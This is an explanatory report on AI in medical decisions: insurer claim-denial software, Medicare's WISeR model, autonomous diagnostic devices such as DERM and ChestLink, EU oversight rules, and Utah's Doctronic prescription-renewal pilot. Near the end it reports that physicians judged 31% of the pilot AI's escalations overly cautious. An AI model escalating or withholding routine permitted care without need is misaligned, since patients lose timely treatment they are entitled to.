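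Approval without review makes financial sense when review would cost more than it saves. Suppose software approves 90,000 tests at $400 each, and 2% of them are unnecessary, wasting $720,000. If a nurse reviewed each request for $20 and caught half of the unnecessary tests, the insurer would spend $1.8 million to save $360,000. For 9,000 operations at $20,000 each, the same 2% would waste $3.6 million. If a $100 review of each operation also caught half of the unnecessary ones, the insurer would spend $900,000 to save $1.8 million.

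If software approves an unnecessary operation, the insurer loses money and the patient can suffer an infection or a blood clot. The approval may also reassure the patient that the surgery was needed. Dishonest providers can exploit automatic approval by learning which codes the software accepts and using them whatever the patient's condition. An insurer can limit these risks by having people check a random sample of automatic approvals and by excluding expensive or dangerous procedures from automatic approval.

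A ban on automated denials can also miss harm that software causes by withholding approval. If an insurer sets its software to approve only 40% of requests, the other 60% join a queue for human review. The software denies nothing, but those patients wait longer for treatment. California and Nebraska partly address this by restricting delays as well as denials. A long queue also pressures doctors to hurry, as it does reviewers of drug advertisements.

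### What would show that a doctor really decided

A signature on a denial letter proves very little about how the doctor reached the decision. Insurers' software logs and appeal files are better evidence, though both have weaknesses.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is far too short to read a medical file, but the average doesn't show how much the time varied between claims. If doctors spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the rest, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. A regulator should therefore ask for the time spent on each claim.

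A longer time is weaker evidence, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. An insurer can also set a minimum time that looks reasonable but is still too short. Cigna's internal dashboards from early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to a ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Former medical director Debby Day recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do the cases well in four minutes. Speed targets like these may be better evidence of how an insurer wants its doctors to work than the time doctors actually spend.

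**Records opened.** A log showing that the doctor never opened the patient's file is strong evidence against a real decision, provided there was a file to open. But opening a file does not prove that the doctor read it, and if this became the main test, an insurer could have the software open every file automatically, or show the doctor an AI summary that left out the reason for the request.

Even a doctor who reads the record can make a poor decision. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. But the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. An independent reviewer later judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid more than seven months after the blood was drawn. The second doctor at least gave a reason specific to the patient, so others could see what was wrong with it. Requiring such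 a reason for every denial would make bulk signing harder, unless the insurer let AI write the reasons too.

If a doctor has signed 60,000 denials and never overruled the software, it is hard to believe that they considered each case. But a low rate of disagreement can be legitimate, because software that flags only clear mistakes, such as a pregnancy scan billed for a man with a broken wrist, should rarely be wrong. A higher rate doesn't prove that doctors considered each case either, since an insurer could tell them to overturn 3% of denials or have the software flag some obviously valid claims for them to approve.

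Seeing which cases doctors overrule would be more informative. An auditor could add test requests in which the software recommends denial but a note in the file clearly justifies the care. Doctors who read the notes should approve these requests, while doctors who follow a quota would approve them no more often than other requests.

**Overturns on appeal.** In 2023, a congressional committee chair cited figures showing that about 80% of certain prior-authorization denials at Cigna were overturned, according to a follow-up report by ProPublica. In her letter, she suggested only that PxDx might be producing similar mistakes, because the figures did not come from Cigna's commercial plans.

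High overturn rates can mislead because patients choose whether to appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims, 5% of patients appeal, and 80% of them win. The insurer has reversed 4,000 denials, but nobody has re-examined the 95,000 that weren't appealed. Its error rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all of those were correct, to 99%, if all were wrong. The "90% error rate" in the UnitedHealth complaint has the same problem.

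An insurer can also lower its overturn rate without making better decisions, for example by rejecting more appeals or by approving disputed claims before they count as appeals. Finding the true error rate would require independent doctors to review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The doctors should not know what the software recommended. Reviewing 1,000 denials would estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points and would be cheap compared with producing 2.1 million pages for a lawsuit.

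These reviews would measure whether denials were correct, not whether a doctor made them. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the development of PxDx, maintains that Cigna's list is medically sound and most PxDx denials are justified. Even if he is right, the patients could still win on the ground that their plans promised a doctor's decision and they did not get one.

### WISeR: vendors that earn more when Medicare pays less

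Traditional Medicare, the government-run program, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Medicare agency began a six-year experiment called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model covers services the agency considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. Providers can request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed after treatment but before payment.

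Private technology companies carry out the reviews with AI and clinical staff. Their software can help sort requests and compare records with Medicare's coverage criteria, but only an appropriately licensed clinician can decide that a request does not qualify. Like the state laws, WISeR requires a clinician's decision for refusals but not for approvals. A provider can resubmit a refused request with more evidence, and can appeal if Medicare later denies the claim.

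Medicare pays the companies a share of what it saves when they prevent spending on care that does not qualify, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a reason to invest in finding waste. It also means that when a reviewer is unsure about a nerve stimulator costing tens of thousands of dollars, the company may earn money from a refusal but will earn none from an approval. Requiring a clinician's sign-off does not remove that incentive, even if the reviewer is conscientious.

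The agency can offset this incentive by auditing refusals and penalizing companies for wrongful ones. Patients would be better protected if a company lost more for a wrongful refusal than it gained from a correct one, since many wrongful refusals will never be discovered.

A fall in spending would not by itself show that WISeR works, because some providers may stop offering a covered service, even to patients who need it, to avoid the paperwork. The agency could learn more by comparing patients in the six states with similar patients elsewhere, and by checking whether those who were refused had more pain, worse wounds or the same procedure a few months later. It should also publish, for each company, how often clinicians reject the AI's recommendations to approve and how often they reject its recommendations to deny.

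### Whether federal law overrides the state rules

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to replace them with a national framework. The order listed some subjects the legislation should leave to the states, including child safety, but did not list health insurance. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws in California, Nebraska, Texas and Arizona remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

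Opponents would probably find laws aimed at AI easier to attack than general rules about doctors. California's older provision, the one at issue in the Cigna case, would bar a clerk from issuing denials just as it bars an algorithm, so a federal law against state AI regulation might well leave it untouched. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment would have a similar advantage because it covers recommendations from any source. Congress has also generally respected states' long-standing claim to regulate insurance.

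Older federal laws already limit these statutes more than the executive order does. State rules on coverage decisions generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, which is why most of the claims against UnitedHealth failed. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state laws that affect employers' health plans. It exempts state insurance regulation, but that regulation largely does not reach employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and use an insurer only to handle the claims. In the Cigna case, the judge agreed that ERISA bars state-law claims to recover lost benefits, but part of the remaining plaintiffs' claim under California's unfair competition law survived.

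Two patients in California with the same illness and cards from the same insurer could therefore have different rights. If the state regulates a patient's policy, SB 1120 requires a clinician to consider the patient's history before the insurer denies treatment. A patient whose employer funds its own plan may have to rely on federal claims rules and the plan's terms on who decides.

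## Diagnostic devices that regulators let act alone

A few diagnostic devices can rule out a disease without a clinician looking at the image, even though a mistake can leave the patient untreated. Insurers' software is more restricted, and in many states it may approve care but not refuse it. Regulators let a diagnostic device act alone on one narrow task at a time, after the maker submits evidence of how well the device performs that task.

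### LumineticsCore: a diabetic eye test in the family doctor's clinic

The FDA authorised the first such device, IDx-DR, in April 2018. Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Early retinopathy often has no symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many don't get them. Because LumineticsCore analyses an image, it could not have qualified for the US exemption for clinical decision support.

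Clinic staff photograph each eye twice with a special camera. If the pictures aren't good enough to analyse, the software prompts them to take new ones. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient should have another test in 12 months. The family doctor doesn't need to know how to read a retinal photograph. The result covers only diabetic retinopathy, so a patient with a clear result could still have glaucoma.

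The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The researchers compared the software's results with grades on the detailed ETDRS scale. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the software detected 87.2% of people with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The software could analyse the images of 96.1% of patients.

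Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 87 of the 100 and miss the other 13, whose next test would be in a year. It would also refer about 84 patients who didn't need it, though a specialist would examine them before any treatment. The 13 missed patients would mostly have less advanced disease, because the software caught 97.6% of those who needed immediate evaluation.

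The trial report cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same scale. These results suggest that specialists' examinations miss many cases, but they don't prove that the software beats specialists, because the patients were different.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that accuracy fell when the researchers counted patients who had no picture or whose pictures the software could not analyse. The software has not cleared these patients, so a clinic that records them as negative will miss any disease they have.

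The FDA has also cleared EyeArt, a competitor to LumineticsCore. US clinics have had a billing code for automated retinal analysis since 2021, so they can charge for the test without a specialist reading the image.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind LumineticsCore, has argued that the maker of an autonomous device should be liable for its wrong results if the clinic used it as authorised. The company has carried malpractice insurance, as doctors do. A family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't check the device's result, so it would be hard to blame the doctor for relying on it. The clinic would still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to pass on a referral.

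### ChestLink: X-rays that no radiologist reads

Oxipit, a company in Vilnius, launched ChestLink in 2022 as the first product with an EU certificate for reporting some chest X-rays autonomously. When ChestLink classes an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it removes the image from the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists read the rest as before. ChestLink is certified in Class IIb, the second-highest EU risk class for medical devices. Sectra (2026), a Swedish imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026.

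Oxipit (2026) claims that ChestLink identifies normal chest X-rays "with 99.9% sensitivity". Presumably this means it passes 999 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, not that it clears 999 of every 1,000 normal ones. Software tuned to miss very few abnormal X-rays has to leave many normal ones for people to read. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of such software with sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%.

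Sectra's announcement doesn't give the share of X-rays that ChestLink clears in practice, but the published specificities allow a rough estimate. If a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and half are normal, software with those specificities would clear between 14,000 and 33,500 of the normal ones. It would also wrongly clear 500 abnormal X-rays if its sensitivity were 99%, or 50 if it were the 99.9% that Oxipit claims. The harm would depend on which abnormalities it missed, since an old rib fracture and a small tumour both count as abnormal.

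Radiologists don't fully agree on what "normal" means. One study cited by Nash and colleagues counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no chronic changes or anatomical variations, and put X-rays with minor findings in a separate category, "unremarkable". A hospital that lets a device clear both categories will save more of its radiologists' time, but it has to be sure that the findings it ignores are minor.

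UK radiation law prevents hospitals from using ChestLink autonomously. According to Nash and colleagues, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a human operator to be the final signatory of the report. The regulations also treat a report as a clinical evaluation that takes account of why the doctor asked for the X-ray. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that analyses only the image would not suggest one.

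Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) suggests that these concerns lessen if a radiologist can sign the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality assurance. But the signature provides a second opinion only if the radiologist looks at the image, which is the work ChestLink was supposed to save.

Nash and colleagues support autonomous reporting in principle and want radiologists, regulators, manufacturers and patients to agree on the safety standards that would justify changing the law. They also warn that the remaining radiologists, who would see only difficult X-rays all day, may tire faster and lose confidence in calling an image normal, and that trainees would get less practice at it. Patients may take longer to persuade. In a survey Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

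### DERM: discharge from an urgent cancer pathway

British hospitals can let AI rule out skin cancer but not a chest abnormality, partly because the UK's radiation rules don't apply to photographs of skin. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is certified in Class III, the EU's highest risk class for devices. It assesses moles and other skin lesions in adults whose GP has referred them urgently for suspected cancer.

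Hospital staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then classifies it as one of several types, using the more serious type if the lesion has features of more than one. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes. If DERM labels it as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

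About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, including those under hair, on nails, and on the palms or soles, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use.

In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. During that time, a health professional should review the results of people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin. In one of the main studies, 1% of the participants had black skin, and in another, none did. The company's own data showed no missed cancers in patients with black or brown skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small. NICE reviewed the guidance in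 March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read, in which a clinician also reviews DERM's result, and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how their staff are using it. It also recommends getting patients' informed consent. The British Association of Dermatologists was stricter in 2025, wanting every patient to have some input from a dermatologist until there was more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*.

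The best figures on autonomous use come from two hospital sites, where 8,391 patients went through the pathway without a routine second read. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that 86% of patients consented to an autonomous decision. Based on DERM's results alone, the sites would have discharged 37% and 32% of patients. After exclusions, they discharged 31% and 25% without a clinician's review. The researchers described missed cancers as rare and found no adverse outcomes during follow-up. However, some skin cancers grow slowly, so a patient with a missed cancer might not have come back yet.

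Skin Analytics (2026) announced in October that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would start using DERM from the autumn, joining the 25 trusts already using it across England.

### What the second reader finds

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,230 lesions at a Salford hospital that still reviewed every discharge DERM proposed. Independent dermatologists reviewed 519 of the lesions, including 208 whose images were unsuitable for DERM to analyse. They discharged 231 of the other 311 patients and sent 80 to an appointment. Four of the 80 had a cancer that DERM had labelled benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread.

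The four missed cancers amount to about 1.3% of the 311 patients. Skin Analytics says DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer. At that rate, it would miss one or two cancers among 311 patients. The difference could be due to chance. The true number at Salford could also be higher than four, because the hospital had no biopsy results for the 231 patients whom both DERM and the reviewer considered safe to discharge.

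Those 80 appointments led to four cancer diagnoses, or one for every 20 patients. In the urgent pathway as a whole, about 6% of referrals, or one in 17, turn out to be cancer. The appointments that the second readers added therefore led to cancer diagnoses at about the same rate as ordinary urgent ones, which is a good argument for keeping the second read, though four cancers are too few to settle the matter.

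The argument against a second read is that dermatologists' time is scarce. NHS England says that in 2023/24, 120,000 people on the urgent pathway waited longer than the 28-day standard for a diagnosis or an all-clear. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that, for every 10,000 urgent referrals, autonomous use saves about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 compared with a second read.

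NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. If 7,500 of the 10,000 referrals are eligible for DERM and 6% of those have cancer, the second read would find about 14 more cancers. Each would take roughly 64 appointments to find and cost about £4,300, a much less favourable ratio than at Salford. That ratio is partly based on estimates from a company that wants hospitals to drop the second read, but even an accurate ratio might not justify the second read if those appointments would otherwise go to patients with more dangerous cancers.

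A fair comparison also has to count the cancers that people miss. In one study that NICE considered, DERM detected 94% of cancers and dermatologists looking at photographs detected 97%. In another, DERM detected 96% and dermatologists seeing patients in person detected 93.8%. Neither study formally tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent, and the confidence intervals overlapped. NICE concluded there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, which is weaker than evidence that it is equally sensitive.

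### Breast screening: fewer readers, but always one

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, used AI to decide which scans needed two readers. The software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The radiologists also had the software's findings to help them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

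*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 with standard double reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the later results, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%, without a significant rise in false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports that the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and often indicate that a reader missed something, was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI did not make the rate materially worse.

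The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from the two readings per scan that double reading takes to about 1.12, so roughly 12% of scans had two readers and the rest had one. MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace the second radiologist for most scans, but it provides no direct evidence on replacing the first, because a radiologist read every scan.

In the study of software versions, which used Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. A programme that let the software clear every exam scored below 10 would have missed the other 12.9%, about one in eight, which suggests what the first reader contributes. A programme could miss fewer cancers by setting a much lower cut-off, much as ChestLink clears only high-confidence normal X-rays, but it would need a new trial to find out how many it would still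 miss.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification, as ChestLink and DERM do. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must, in proportion to its risks, be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly;
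- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A hospital could have all these powers without anyone approving each result. For DERM, it might appoint a consultant who monitors the figures, can recall patients after a wrong discharge, and can switch the whole pathway back to human review. Reversing an output here means recalling a patient who has already been given the all-clear, so the hospital can use this power only if it finds out about the mistake.

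The article itself supports this reading. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU lawmakers could evidently have required similar approval before a medical device's output takes effect, but they did not.

Article 14 doesn't yet bind the makers of medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, their start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a separate date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment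 and credit scoring.

Until then, makers of these devices must meet the EU's medical device rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) says the Omnibus deal left medical technology subject to both sets of requirements. This could change before 2028, because the European Commission has proposed making the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it would not govern DERM's use in NHS hospitals.

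### Sign-off on the product, and the monitoring it needs

When DERM discharges a patient, no accountable person has approved that result, so these devices break the rule that AI output takes effect only after sign-off. People have instead approved the device itself. The FDA or an EU certification body judged it safe enough for a stated use, and a hospital then chose to rely on it.

Letting these devices act alone is easier to defend than letting a general chatbot do so. Each device answers one question about one kind of image, so researchers can test it on thousands of cases with known answers. DERM's algorithm also does not change during use. All three devices send suspicious results to a person, so only negative results go unchecked. This limits the human workload, but it leaves all the risk with the patients whose results nobody reviews.

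Radiologists and dermatologists who review negative results correct individual errors, and the hospital can use their corrections to measure how often the software fails. If nobody reviews these results, the hospital loses both the corrections and the measurement. Nash and colleagues note that the usual audits, which look for discrepancies between readers, are impossible without a reader. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has cleared, and warn against relying on reports of harm, because staff report few of the problems that occur with medical devices.

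A random sample has to be large to be useful. Suppose a trust sends 10,000 patients a year through DERM and discharges 28% of them, or 2,800, without review. The table shows how many missed cancers an audit would find if DERM missed cancer in 0.5% of the patients it discharged, and if that rate doubled to 1%. It assumes the auditors recognise every cancer.

| Audit | Discharges checked | Missed cancers at 0.5% | Missed cancers at 1% |
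|---|---|---|---|
| One trust, 5% sample | 140 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| One trust, every discharge | 2,800 | 14 | 28 |
| 25 trusts, 5% samples combined | 3,500 | 17.5 | 35 |

A single trust that checked one discharge in twenty would have almost no chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled, and checking every discharge would bring back the second read. Combining small samples from many trusts would work, so the monitoring needs to be national even though each hospital decides when to stop using the second reader. NHS England says it will set up an independent group to advise on what data to collect. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives hospitals guidance on equivalent monitoring in radiology.

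Auditors can miss the same cancers as the software, so hospitals should also check later whether discharged patients appear in cancer registries. An early study of DERM, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, found that no patient DERM had discharged had come back to the service with cancer in the same lesion. This was encouraging, but the study would not have counted patients who went to another hospital or whose cancer nobody had found yet.

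Monitoring also has to start again when the product changes. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of the breast-screening software gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but a later update could perform worse. The authorised use can also change. Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that it had clearance for DERM Zero, which autonomously assesses ordinary smartphone pictures taken without the magnifying lens. Pharmacies and GPs could use it on people whom no doctor has referred. Years of results from hospital photographs are limited evidence of how well it will work there, because the pictures and patients will be different.

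Someone also needs the authority to act on bad results. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, states in *Response* that it aims to detect at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, and checks performance every quarter. The company also says its certification body reviews its safety reports. Before a hospital stops using second readers, it should still decide what miss rate would make it bring them back, and name the person who can order this without the company's agreement.

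## Prescriptions issued by AI: the Utah pilots

Utah is letting companies offer AI prescribing so that the state can collect evidence about it, whereas the makers of autonomous diagnostic devices had to submit evidence before a regulator let the devices act alone. Utah's first pilot, with Doctronic, covers only renewals of medicines a clinician has already prescribed. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, one of which lets AI issue a patient's first prescription for acne.

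### What the state agrees not to enforce

The pilots run in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a state suspends certain rules for a supervised, time-limited trial. Utah's legislature created the sandbox in 2024, and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs it. The office can suspend a rule only if the regulator in charge of it also signs. For prescribing, that regulator is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

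The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The division promises not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, or for breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue. Either Doctronic or the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which also ends the protection.

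The division also promises not to discipline a doctor whose name appears on the renewals if the doctor relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A doctor who reads the case and approves it does more than that, so the promise arguably doesn't apply. Doctors who review cases would then have less protection than those who don't.

According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician signs and approves every refill, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. Under a protocol, however, physicians approve the system, and nobody has to look at the individual prescription. The office also describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched". The standards have not changed, but the division has agreed not to enforce several of them against doctors who only supply their names.

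### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose the woman who waited four hours in an emergency room for her blood pressure tablets lived in Utah and took amlodipine, a common drug on Doctronic's list. She could open Doctronic's web app at any hour and create a free account. An outside company would verify her identity, and she would photograph her pill bottle or an old label. The software would read the name, drug and dose, and check the name against her verified identity. If it couldn't read the label or match the name, it would stop the request and give her an email address for technical support.

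Doctronic then queries Surescripts, a national network that holds patients' medication histories. If another clinician has since changed her dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks her what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

If the patient's answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI can authorise a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal. It may not change the dose or start a new drug. In the first phase of the pilot, a physician must approve the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In later phases, the AI sends it directly. The pharmacist can see that AI generated the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

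The AI must refer a case to a physician if the case is too complex for its set limits, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests the drug may be causing a problem. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

The original list had 192 drugs, including vitamin E, contraceptives, blood thinners, and treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

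Doctronic does not notify the doctor who wrote the original prescription. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves this to patients, though it sends its data to Surescripts, where the doctor's record system can retrieve it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, points out in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. The woman's doctor may have given her no more refills for that reason. The agreement partly deals with this by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

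### When doctors stop approving renewals in advance

Under the signed agreement, physicians sign off on every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy only for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a pass mark. It also originally counted patients on all drugs together. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, each drug would have had 1.3 patients on average. Most patients would have been on the common drugs, so Doctronic could have finished the first phase without renewing any prescriptions for blood thinners.

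The state has since changed this rule so that each group of medicines moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. This is a considerable improvement, but 250 prescriptions can come from far fewer than 250 patients. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third drug.

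Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article says Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

Doctronic's initial term ran until October 2026. The office can grant 12-month extensions, but they are not automatic. Anyone relying on these terms should check the office's list of authorised pilots for an extension or a change of phase.

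### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

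The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that such letters should originate in public meetings. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

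The state's reply is a good defence of the first phase but a much weaker one of the later phases, in which patients will get renewals that no clinician has seen.

But the board may have overstated how carefully doctors review renewals now. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the office notes that a clinician covering for a colleague often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, though it acknowledges that precise national data are lacking. Utah pharmacists may also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. Comparing the AI with an ideal doctor would therefore be unfair, as would comparing it with no care at all.

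### Whether the AI needs the patient's medical record

The memorandum mainly concerns whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed the woman's amlodipine, but it doesn't reliably show her blood pressure, her kidney tests or a doctor's note that she should stop taking the drug.

The office considered three policies: requiring either the record or a free video appointment with a clinician, recommending them but letting patients decline, and leaving the pilot unchanged. It chose the second and decided to have Doctronic log why patients decline. It argued that a requirement could shut out the people the pilot is supposed to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. However, these people could still have met the requirement by taking the free appointment, so only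 those who refused both would have lost access.

The office gave two other reasons for thinking that a strict requirement would add little safety: physicians reviewed every renewal, and the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But physicians will no longer review every renewal in the second phase, and the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for patients on blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, both of which were on the list.

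The proposed rules would require the AI to screen patients before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. It would ask about signs of bleeding, such as black stools or unusual bruising, and about recent or planned procedures. If a patient answered yes to any question, the case would go to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days. The patient would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would then review the case twice a year.

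These questions could catch the stomach ulcer that the board's chair warned about, if the patient noticed and reported symptoms. They also make the AI less useful, because a patient who still needs blood tests and regular appointments saves less time than one who takes amlodipine.

### The case from access and cost

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Mello accepts that these problems are real. Many patients can't easily visit a doctor or afford to, and doctors who handle renewals by email often do so without pay. She thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis, despite her concerns about its design.

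A late renewal can also harm a patient. The memorandum cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion. But easier renewals don't help patients who stop a drug because of its side effects. Pavelle told Fierce that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, and his examples include patients who can't afford the drug.

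About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a status update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because Doctronic was due to measure most of them in later phases. The office had heard anecdotes about useful features such as service in several languages. To find out whether the pilot prevents gaps in treatment, the state could compare how many days Doctronic's patients and similar patients elsewhere go without their medicine.

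### The first five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

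Neither TechTarget nor Fierce gives the number of cases, though Fierce describes the sample as small. An agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 95% if the AI had recommended 100 renewals, and about 89% to 93% if it had recommended 1,000.

Fierce also reports 97% agreement, which is the share of all recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians considered appropriate. The second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests.

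| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

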